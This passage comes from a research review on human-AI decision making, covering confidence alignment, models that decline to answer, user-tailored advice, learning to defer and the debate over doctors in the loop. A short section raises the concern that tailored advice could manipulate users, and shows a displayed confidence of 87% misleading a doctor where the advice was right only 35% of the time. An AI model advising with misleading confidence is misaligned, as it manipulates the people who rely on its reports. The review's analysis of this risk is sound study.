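*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea more directly in an experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, the computer picked a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player saw 21 cards from the pile, stated how confident they were that the picked card was red, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's probability and could revise their answer. Players gained a point for a correct final guess, lost one for a wrong guess, and received a bonus of 12 pence per point at the end.

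In three of the groups, the AI was calibrated by design. For each probability it displayed, half of the piles contained more red cards than the probability implied and half contained fewer. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards the players saw.

In the worst-aligned group, players were likely to see too few red cards when the pile had more red than the AI's probability implied, and too many when it had less. So their own evidence was most misleading when the AI's probability needed correcting. A second group saw cards biased in the opposite direction, and a third saw an unbiased sample. A fourth saw the same kind of cards as the worst-aligned group, but with AI probabilities that the researchers had corrected using data from 302 of the 703 participants.

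| Cards shown to players | Maximum alignment error | AI's calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI's probability | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Same bias, AI corrected | 0.12 | 0.033 |
| Biased away from the AI's probability | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.055 |

When players' first guess wasn't the best one for the pile, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. Better calibration can't explain this, because the worst-aligned group's AI had a lower calibration error than the AI in either better-aligned group.

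But alignment may not explain all of it either, because the groups saw different cards. Someone who has just seen strongly misleading cards may be harder to persuade, whatever the AI displays. The researchers made the comparison fairer by comparing only rounds that started with the same kind of guess, right or wrong, but the groups' wrong guesses still came from different piles and evidence.

The corrected group is a cleaner test because only the AI's probabilities changed. Its players made the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often than players in the worst-aligned group, whether their first guess had been right or wrong. The evidence for this difference was very strong when the first guess had been right but weak when it had been wrong. The correction cut the maximum alignment error by 40% but helped people only a little. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect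 from a finer correction or one based on more data, which is plausible but untested.

Alignment may matter more over time. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how quickly someone can learn when to trust an AI. If a player has four levels of confidence and the AI has 13, there are 52 combinations. When alignment is poor, knowing the right decision for one combination may not help with any other, so the player has to learn each one separately. Perfect alignment reduces the task to learning four thresholds, one for each level of the player's own confidence.

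They measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Without alignment, no learning method can guarantee that regret over T rounds will grow more slowly than:

√(number of human levels × number of AI levels × T)

With perfect alignment, regret no longer depends on the number of AI levels, though it includes a logarithmic factor in T. With 13 AI levels, this would cut regret by a factor of about 3.6, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

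The researchers then ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Alignment was imperfect, but algorithms that assumed it still learned with less regret than one that didn't, except on the income task, where alignment was worst. This analysis involved no new participants, so it shows how fast an algorithm could learn, and people may be much slower. The theory also assumes that the learner always finds out the right answer, but radiologists often don't, as the disputed scans showed.

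### Models that decline to answer

Language models can also warn people by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its main score penalises wrong answers, unlike benchmarks that only mark answers right or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A model can lower this rate by declining to answer.

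Which model is best depends on which of these measures is used. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score on the test, Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate.

A high overall ranking doesn't imply a low rate of guessing either. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second across a wide range of tests, but the model guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports a rate of only 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

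Neither test involved human users, so they don't show which model leads to better decisions. But they do suggest how a model that answers fewer questions correctly could help more. Suppose one model is right on 65% of questions and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another is right on only 50% and guesses on 4% of the rest. A user believes every answer, looks up the questions that the model declines to answer, and gets 80% of those right:

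| Per 100 questions | Frequent guesser | Rare guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 21 | 2 |
| No answer | 14 | 48 |
| Share of given answers that are correct | 76% | 96% |
| User's final accuracy | 76% | 88% |

The user does better with the second model if they can find the right answer to more than about 45% of the questions they look up, but they have to look up more than three times as many questions as with the first. If they have no time to look anything up, the first model is better.

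Updates can change how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with its successor GPT-6 Astra, then rose slightly to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra, all at maximum effort. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always gave an answer, so getting one did almost nothing to help users tell whether it was a guess. Getting an answer from GPT-6 Astra is a somewhat better sign, but users have no easy way to notice the change. Experiments like the Marvin game could show whether people adjust to such updates, but there seem to be none yet for language models.

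## Can a model be trained for the person who will use it?

People struggle to adapt to a model whose errors follow no clear pattern or change with each update. Developers can instead adapt the model to its users, using data on what those users get wrong or how they respond to advice. Bansal and colleagues adapted a model to a hypothetical rational user, represented by a formula, and this barely improved the team's payoff. Later methods use richer data, but researchers have tested several of them only on simulated people.

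### Training on the cases people find hard

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained a model together with a rule for when to ask a person. The system receives a case x and either answers alone or pays a cost c to get a person's answer h. Training tries to maximise the average of:

q(x) × [u(y, m(x, h)) − c] + (1 − q(x)) × u(y, m(x))

Here q(x) is 1 if the system asks and 0 if it doesn't, m is the system's answer, y is the truth, and u is the value of giving that answer. Ordinary training uses only u(y, m(x)).

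A yes-or-no choice gives no gradient, so q can take any value between 0 and 1 during training. In one version, the system blends the person's answer with the model's probabilities, using weights of q and 1 − q, and training minimises the blend's loss plus c × q. With log loss and a q of 0.9, raising the model's probability for the true answer from 60% to 70% lowers the loss by only 0.01 if the person was right, but by 0.15 if the person was wrong. Improving the model on cases people get wrong therefore reduces the loss most.

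Wilder and colleagues used two datasets to compare this joint training with the usual approach, which trains the model alone and then adds the rule for when to ask the person. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. The person's answer was one volunteer's label, and the truth was the consensus of more than 30. In CAMELYON16, pathologists under time pressure examined 127 slides for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, and an expert with unlimited time supplied the correct diagnoses.

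The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss, which combines errors with a penalty for asking the person. The figures are averages over a range of penalties, for systems that estimate the value of a person's answer before asking for it.

| Task | Model | Average reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 9.0% |
| Cancer | One layer | 4.5% |
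| Cancer | Two layers, 20 hidden units | 1.8% |
| Cancer | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 0.03% |

The benefit shrinks as the models get larger and can fit more of the data. It grows when some errors matter more than others. Doubling the penalty for a missed cancer raised the last figure to 1.7%.

On the cancer slides, 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the cases. The ordinary model was wrong on 29% of that group, while the jointly trained model made no errors there. In exchange, it made more errors on slides that the pathologists almost always got right. But the group had only about 13 of the 127 slides, and the overall loss fell by just 2%.

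The pathologists and volunteers recorded their answers in advance and never saw the model's output. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to compensate for people's weaknesses, but not that people would use its advice well.

### A less accurate algorithm that helped more

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) also model how people respond to advice. Their algorithm can recommend "yes", recommend "no", or give no recommendation. They assume that a recommendation never pushes someone in the opposite direction. If the algorithm gives a recommendation and the person complies, it becomes the final decision. Otherwise, the final decision is the one the person would have made without advice.

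A recommendation to hire an applicant is useful only if it changes the manager's decision from rejection to hiring. The value of an algorithm's hiring recommendations therefore depends on how good the applicants are in those cases, whereas its accuracy also reflects applicants the manager would have hired anyway.

How people respond to one recommendation can also depend on the others the algorithm makes. "Hire" means little if the algorithm recommends everyone, and people can infer something from the absence of a recommendation.

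McLaughlin and Spiess tested these ideas in an online game with 1,083 people. Each participant decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants and could earn a bonus for a correct decision. Participants saw the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineers, 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants were good. Someone who used either the role or the personality type alone perfectly would be right 76% of the time.

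The most accurate algorithm recommended hiring everyone except type A. A "complementary" algorithm also recommended rejecting type E. This made it less accurate, since three of the five type E applicants were good. But two of those three were engineers, whom the participants already knew to hire. Two of the other three type E applicants were bad, so "reject" was the better advice where participants needed help.

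The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of these algorithms, to a version of either that gave no recommendation for types B and C, or to no advice:

| Advice | Algorithm alone | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 69.5% |
| Most accurate algorithm | 76% | 76.2% |
| Most accurate algorithm, no advice on B and C | n/a | 78.8% |
| Complementary algorithm | 72% | 81.6% |
| Complementary algorithm, no advice on B and C | n/a | 80.1% |

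People who used the complementary algorithm were five points more accurate than people who used the most accurate algorithm, even though the complementary algorithm itself was four points less accurate. This is unusually direct evidence of a reversal, because real people did the same task and only the algorithm varied. However, a reversal was easy to produce in this game, because participants were certain about the engineers and knew that the algorithm couldn't see an applicant's role. They also received an explanation of how their algorithm worked. Of the 961 people who got advice, 376 failed at least one question about that explanation, and among them the differences between algorithms were largely insignificant.

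### Designing advice from past decisions

In the game, the designers knew exactly what the participants knew. A real company might have only records of past decisions, and might never learn how good its rejected applicants were.

If the company does know the outcomes, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that it look for managers' mistakes. The algorithm should recommend "hire" for a type of applicant if managers have rejected enough good ones, and "reject" if they have hired enough bad ones. How many are enough depends on how well people choose when to comply. When applied to the decisions of participants who had no advice, this method produces the complementary algorithm only if people are roughly four times as likely to comply when they would otherwise be wrong as when they would be right. Weaker assumptions lead to other algorithms, and the company can't tell from records of unaided decisions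 which assumption is correct.

The company could instead try several algorithms on its managers and, for each type of applicant, keep the recommendation that worked best. If people responded to each recommendation separately, this procedure would do at least as well as the best algorithm in the experiment, which scored 81.6%. But it selected the most accurate algorithm without advice on B and C, which had scored only 78.8%. A likely reason is that "hire" meant different things in different groups. Every sales applicant the complementary algorithm marked "hire" was good, compared with only half of those the selected algorithm marked "hire".

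### Advice only when it is likely to help

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, tailor advice to one expert at a time. The expert makes an initial decision, and their system, TeamRules, then either contradicts it or gives no advice. The expected loss from contradicting the expert is:

P(accept) × loss from the AI's answer + P(reject) × loss from the expert's answer + α

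The last term, α, is the cost of the time the expert spends resolving the disagreement. If every mistake costs 1 and the AI's answer is right with probability r in a yes-or-no task, contradicting the expert is worthwhile only if:

P(accept) × (2r − 1) > α

For example, if α is 0.1 and the AI is 80% likely to be right, the expert has to accept the advice more than about 17% of the time.

TeamRules works as follows:

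1. The expert decides a set of practice cases, states their confidence in each decision, and accepts or rejects advice from an ordinary model.
2. One model uses these responses to estimate how likely the expert is to accept advice, given the expert's confidence and the AI's. Another estimates the probability of each outcome.
3. A program generates many simple candidate rules, such as "predict heart disease if the patient is over 60 and has chest pain".
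4. The training algorithm starts with no rules, so the expert decides everything alone. It then picks a past case, favouring those that contribute most to the total loss, and adds, removes or replaces a rule to improve the result.
5. The algorithm keeps the change if the total loss falls. Early in training, it sometimes keeps a worse set of rules to avoid getting stuck. This continues for 2,000 rounds.
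6. When the expert uses the system, it gives advice only if a rule covers the case and contradicting the expert has a lower expected loss than saying nothing. The displayed confidence is the rule's accuracy on past cases.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on heart disease, loan applications and a fictional dataset about employees leaving their jobs. They simulated all of the experts, using a formula for how people accept advice that came from earlier research on real people. An ordinary advisor sometimes left the expert worse off even when it was more accurate than the expert, while TeamRules generally helped or did no harm.

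In one simulation, a doctor diagnosed 90% of men and 60% of women correctly, but was 97.5% confident about both. Most patients were men, yet 65% of the cases where TeamRules contradicted the doctor involved women. The doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept advice about women from TeamRules as from the ordinary advisor, because TeamRules selected rules with higher accuracy and confidence.

These results show that the algorithm works when experts behave as the formula predicts. But the same formula generated the responses used for both training and testing, so the results provide little evidence of how much a real doctor would benefit.

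### Rewarding the whole conversation

A chatbot's user may not be able to say at first exactly what they want. Standard training with human feedback mostly rewards the next reply, so a complete-looking answer to a vague request can score better than a useful question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply according to the conversation that follows:

Reward = average of (task success + engagement − length penalty) over possible continuations

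To generate the continuations, another language model played a user whose goal the assistant couldn't see. In one example, this user wanted code to split a text file into words, but the original assistant's code also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. A reward for the helpfulness of the next reply scored that answer higher than a clarifying question, while the conversation-level reward scored the question higher because it led to correct code.

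Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants based on Llama 3.1 8B: the original model, a version instructed to ask questions, and CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM. People also spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the version instructed to ask questions. However, participants rated their own documents, so we don't know whether other readers would have preferred the ones written with CollabLLM.

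Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, a much stronger model overall. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of clear questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4o.

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant to predict how the user will reply to a draft, and then to revise the draft before showing it. With simulated users, this assistant got 79.6% accuracy on maths problems, compared with 74.1% for one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Encouraging the assistant to ask more questions lowered its scores in maths, coding and writing, so the benefit doesn't come simply from asking more often.

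### When the simulated person is wrong

An assistant trained with a simulated user can learn behavior that works only for that simulated user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same small assistant with different simulated users and asked 283 real people to compare versions side by side while writing.

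One simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a person. Training against it raised the assistant's score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but real people preferred the trained assistant to the original in only 50.6% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. When the assistant was trained against a simulator fine-tuned on real people's messages to chatbots, people preferred it to the original in 58.1% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%).

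Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to simulated users who were too cooperative and predictable. CollabLLM also used simulated users, but it improved real people's ratings. The two studies used different assistants and rewards, and either difference could explain the different results.

In that experiment, a poor simulation mostly wasted the training, but a wrong model of how an expert responds to advice can also do harm. When Wolczynski and colleagues made their simulated doctor's responses differ more from the ones TeamRules had learned, the benefit shrank. In some settings where disagreements carried a large penalty, the doctor did worse with the advice than alone. The researchers suggest testing each advisor with its user on practice cases and not deploying it if it makes the results worse.

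Getting the data may be the biggest obstacle. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) describes the supply of human predictions as a main limitation of this approach. For heart disease, TeamRules had around 500 training cases, each with a simulated doctor's decision and confidence. A hospital may have records of a real doctor's decisions, but probably not of the doctor's confidence in each one or responses to advice.

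People may also respond differently to the new advisor. TeamRules learns from how the expert responds to an ordinary model that always gives advice, then replaces it with one that often withholds advice. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Noti and Chen, which found that people rely more on advice when a system sometimes withholds it, so the original estimates of how the expert responds could soon be out of date.

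An assistant can keep learning while someone uses it. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) does this by storing the user's preferences in a memory across sessions, and reports a user study that supports its findings. Learning a user's preferences is probably easier than learning a doctor's blind spots, because doctors often don't find out whether a diagnosis was right.

### Is tailored advice honest?

Wolczynski and colleagues want advice to be convincing as well as accurate, which raises the concern that a system could learn to manipulate its user. TeamRules isn't designed to exaggerate its confidence, but the number it displays can still be badly misleading.

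In one simulation, a missed case of heart disease counted three times as much as a false alarm. When TeamRules contradicted the doctor, it was right only 35% of the time, although its average displayed confidence was 87%. The ordinary advisor was right 34% of the time, with an average displayed confidence of 96%. Here too, a confidence figure that is accurate on average can mislead when the AI and the doctor disagree.

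The doctor might still be right to follow the advice. Because a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, diagnosing the disease is worthwhile whenever its probability is above 25%. But an honest display would show the doctor both the 35% probability and how much worse a miss is, so that they could accept the advice for the right reason.

Withholding advice can also leave a doctor's mistake unchallenged. Suppose α, the penalty for contradicting the doctor, is 0.1, the AI is 90% likely to be right, and the doctor would accept its advice only 10% of the time. Contradicting the doctor has an expected benefit of 0.08, which is less than α, so the system gives no advice even though the doctor is probably wrong. The doctor may take this as agreement, and the patient loses a small chance of a correct diagnosis. A hospital could avoid this by sending such cases to a second doctor.

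Designers can tailor a model's advice to what people already know without misleading them or keeping the tailoring secret. The participants in the hiring game knew how their algorithm made its recommendations, and the results were stronger among those who answered every question about it correctly.

### Would a better model help more?

In the hiring game, changing the algorithm's recommendations raised people's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, even though the algorithm had no new information. People using the most accurate algorithm did about as well as that algorithm alone. If that stayed true as the algorithm improved, it would have to be right about 82% of the time instead of 76%, with about a quarter fewer errors, for its users to match those of the complementary algorithm. People in ChatBench gained a similar five points from using GPT-4o instead of Llama-3.1-8b, though the tasks were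 very different.

For language models, a better base model can matter much more than training for the user. With simulated users, CollabLLM's training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on difficult maths problems from 11.0% to 16.5%. On problems of the same difficulty from the same collection, Zeng and colleagues' baseline, a newer model of about the same size, scored 74.1%. The simulated users and training methods differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the gap is more than ten times the gain from either CollabLLM or the method that predicts users' replies.

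Tailoring seems most useful when the model needs information that only the user has. Suh and colleagues found that training with the more realistic simulated user instead of the role-played one helped most with creative writing, role-playing and editing. It made no significant difference to maths or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on finding out what the user wants.

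## Which cases should the person, the model or both decide?

Training a model for its user can improve its advice, but in most of the teams described so far, the person made every final decision. A hospital could instead let the model decide some cases alone and send the others to a radiologist, with or without the model's advice.

### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* means training a system to hand some cases to a person and decide the rest itself. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced the idea. Older methods let a model abstain for a fixed penalty, regardless of who took over. Learning to defer instead counts the mistakes the person will make on the cases it hands over. If the model is 70% sure, it should keep a case when the person would be right 60% of the time, but hand it over when the person would be right 90% of the time.

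The system's loss is the average over all cases of:

(1 − r) × model's loss + r × (person's loss + c)

Here r is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the cost of asking. If every mistake costs 1 and asking is free, the best rule is to defer when the person is more likely to be right on this case than the model's best guess:

P(person right | x) > largest P(answer | x)

If asking has a cost, the left side has to be larger by at least c.

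To get a usable gradient, Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides 100% among the ordinary answers and "defer", and training minimises:

−ln(share for the true answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × ln(share for "defer")

The loss is lowest when each option's share is proportional to the probability that the option is right. For example, if a scan has a 70% chance of showing a clot and a radiologist would be right about it 90% of the time, the ideal shares are 0.7/1.9 = 37% for "clot", 16% for "no clot" and 47% for "defer". The system picks the option with the largest share, so it defers, as the rule requires.

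Real models can't always reach this ideal, so developers have to choose where a model does well. In an invented example, half of a hospital's scans are routine and half show patients who have had surgery:

| | Model A | Model B | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine scans | 85% | 95% | 80% |
| Scans after surgery | 85% | 65% | 90% |
| All scans | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| System that defers scans after surgery | 87.5% | 92.5% | n/a |

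Model B is five points less accurate than model A over all scans, but the system is five points more accurate with model B. Model B's weakness on scans taken after surgery doesn't lower the system's accuracy, because the radiologist reads all of those.

The calculation assumes that the radiologist stays 90% accurate on these scans after the model takes over the routine ones. But people may check more or less carefully when their mix of cases changes, and knowing that a case was sent to them may change what they expect to find.

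### Where automation beats assistance

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) allows for such changes. It reports the fact-checking experiment that Moehring contrasted with the one on radiologists.

The method relies on a function V(x). An AI gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true, and V(x) is how often people classify such statements correctly after seeing x. It reflects everything people do with the number, including ignoring it, trusting it too much or checking less carefully. A designer can therefore use V(x) without knowing why people respond as they do.

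If the AI decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). It should therefore decide alone wherever V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x), because at those values people fail to copy the AI when doing so would make them more accurate. A perfect reasoner would never do worse than the AI alone, so the only reason to automate would be to save time.

The experiment's first stage gave these estimates at three values of x:

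| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone | People who see the probability | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

The designer must also choose how much to tell people about the cases they get. If V is convex (curved upwards like a bowl), giving people the exact probability is at least as good as giving them a vaguer signal. Dell'Acqua argues that better advice can make people careless. If so, V would not be convex, because a vaguer signal would keep people working. In the fact-checking data, V looked roughly convex, and a statistical test found no evidence against this.

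All of this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on x. A displayed probability of 70% must lead to the same accuracy whether the AI is 70% sure about every statement in a group or 50% sure about half of them and 90% sure about the rest. The assumption fails if people and the AI find the same statements easy. Among statements with the same true answer, the correlation between people's judgments and the AI's was only 0.13 to 0.20, so the assumption was roughly right here. It would be riskier for a radiologist and a model that read the same image.

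### Testing five policies

In July 2024, 1,501 US adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no web access, but could search the web themselves. They learned the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probability estimates improved their chance of winning another $20.

People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But they did worse than the AI when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, and better in between. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time.

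Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested them on new participants in September 2024. Each participant judged eight statements under each policy:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people don't see its probability on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
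| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result, but two of the gaps were larger than chance would easily explain. People without AI did better than predicted, probably because the statements where the AI's confidence is high are also slightly easier for people.

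The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points and beat people who saw the AI's probability on every statement by 2.6 points. Showing people the probability on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. This makes sense, because a probability of 55% gives people very little information about whether a statement is true.

Selective automation also saved time. People who decided everything with the AI's help spent an average of 44.6 seconds per statement. With selective automation, the average over all statements, including the automated ones, fell to 20 seconds when people saw the AI's probability for the statements left to them and 16 seconds when they didn't.

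If a person has to decide every case, the AI's help matters more. It raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, and the version with only three possible probabilities worked just as well.

The results also show that designers can go wrong by assuming that people behave the same with and without advice. Going by their unaided accuracy, people should have been right on 61% of the statements the AI rated as probably false and 74% of those it rated as probably true. People who saw one of the three probabilities were right on 73% and 78%, respectively.

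### Why people fell short of the AI

The fact-checkers underused the AI mainly because of the overconfidence that Moehring described. Statements that participants called definitely false were true 29% of the time, and those they called definitely true were false 16% of the time. The researchers estimated that participants' accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points if they had given their own evidence the right weight, but by only 0.1 if they had given the AI's probability the right weight. Using both perfectly would have added 2.2 points. This analysis wasn't in the study's preregistered plan, and it assumes that everyone combined the evidence in the same way.

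The radiologists in the earlier experiment gave too little weight to the AI, not too much to their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know how good they are but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is only a guess, because there was just one experiment on each group and the tasks were very different. If it is right, building trust in the AI would help radiologists more than it would help amateur fact-checkers.

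People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. But across all statements in the second stage, showing the AI's probability reduced the average time only from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds and had almost no effect on the quality of people's own judgments. The quality fell most clearly on the few statements the AI was confident were false.

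A more complex system could ask people for a probability and combine it with the AI's. The researchers estimated that the best such combination would be right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the policy that divided up the cases.

### What happens when the model improves?

V(x) describes people, so Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the effect of a better model without another experiment. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, for probabilities on 5,000 of the statements, and assumed that people would respond to them as they had to GPT-4o's:

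| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people under the best policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People who decide every case would be about nine percentage points more accurate with Sol than with GPT-4o, so the better model would still improve the team. But they would be 3.4 points less accurate than Sol alone, whereas people with GPT-4o do slightly better than GPT-4o alone. The theory of overlapping information predicts this pattern for a strong enough model.

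The best policy would still leave 139 of every 1,000 statements to people, but their checking would get only about three more right. At the 47 seconds per statement that people took in the first stage, this would take them nearly two hours.

These are estimates, and people may respond differently to a 90% probability from Sol than to one from GPT-4o. Sol also tended to round its probabilities, which makes it harder to identify the cases where people would help. Its true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked were statements whose official label was wrong or ambiguous.

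### Counting the cost of asking

Whether those two hours are worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be and what else the person could be doing. The answer can change from day to day, for instance when a specialist is busy with emergencies. A system trained for one balance between mistakes and the person's time would normally need retraining for another.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this. Its method uses past records to predict what would happen under each option. The options are to accept the AI's answer or to consult a person, with different ways of presenting the AI's advice and combining the two answers. The hospital then supplies the current cost of asking and of each kind of mistake, and the system chooses mainly the options with the lowest predicted total cost.

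Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of scan, and a radiologist who sees its advice is right 92% of the time. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, consulting the radiologist reduces the expected loss from mistakes by 0.12. The system should consult the radiologist on a quiet afternoon, when doing so adds a loss of 0.05, but not during an emergency, when it adds 0.20.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on records of radiologists working with AI, on house-price predictions, and on a yes-or-no task with simulated people. The method did about as well as the alternatives they compared it with, or better. Since the radiologist test used existing records, it doesn't show how radiologists would behave if the system chose their cases. The method also needs records of how people responded to each way of presenting the advice, which many hospitals won't have.

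### Should doctors stay in the loop?

In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone will probably do better than doctors, even doctors who use AI, at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some of this work by 2030. Their most controversial claim is that "as AI improves, having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care" (quoted in Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026).

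Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors scored 15.9% on a subset of 302. More recently, Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reported a study of 76 real emergency cases in which the older o1-preview model found the exact diagnosis or a very close one 67% of the time, while two senior doctors scored 55% and 50%.

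These studies compare AI alone with doctors alone, so they don't show what happens when a doctor reviews the AI's answer. The essay's evidence for that comes from the meta-analyses, in which teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person. But those results are averages over whole tasks, mostly with a person deciding every case. They are a reason not to have a doctor review every case, but they don't show that a hospital should remove doctors from all of them. In the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, having people decide every case lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while having them decide only the most uncertain seventh raised it slightly.

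The American Medical Association (AMA) had already adopted a policy in June 2026 that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. Its chief executive, John Whyte, answered the essay in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), arguing that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine and that doctors have to stay in the loop. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he also objected that many of the studies were simulations, that some weren't blinded, and that patients struggle to give chatbots the relevant facts. *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference* (Southwick, 2026) reports that he still rejects AI as a substitute for doctors, though he thinks doctors will have to use it.

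Both sides have interests at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The AMA represents doctors, whose work AI might replace.

The most useful part of the dispute is whether AI can get the facts from a patient. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that AI will often beat doctors when someone has already selected the facts, and that doctors may sometimes hinder it. But he cited the trial by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public did badly with chatbots, as evidence that patients don't know which facts matter.

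Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, which Wachter (2026) published. They point out that the participants in that trial weren't ill and were describing symptoms from a written scenario. A participant might read about the worst headache of someone's life and tell the chatbot about a "bad headache", a mistake they think a real patient wouldn't make. This objection is reasonable, but it also applies to a study they cite as evidence, in which experts rated Google's AMIE system better than doctors at taking histories, because the patients in that study were actors.

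In a study of 461 real visits, an AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended a treatment. A doctor with access to that recommendation then saw the patient. On average, the doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This shows that AI can sometimes collect the facts it needs. But the study compared recommendations, not patients' later health, and the doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations.

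### Accountability and the law

Many people want a doctor to decide so that someone is responsible when things go wrong. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026, *The BMJ*) argues that this shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors without reliably protecting patients. In one of its examples, a specialist thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care. If the specialist overrides it, they have to document and justify not doing a biopsy, and the patient may come to harm if the AI was right.

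A doctor in this position has a reason to follow the AI even when their own judgment is better. Making one person responsible for every decision can therefore weaken the check that person is supposed to provide. Patients need someone to answer for mistakes, but the law could give that responsibility to the hospital or the developer.

In medicine, AI mostly doesn't decide cases alone at present. epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that regulation and liability assume a supervising clinician, and that there is no payment category for care without one. eMarketer adds in *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* that, under liability rules, doctors are generally expected to exercise independent judgment when they use AI.

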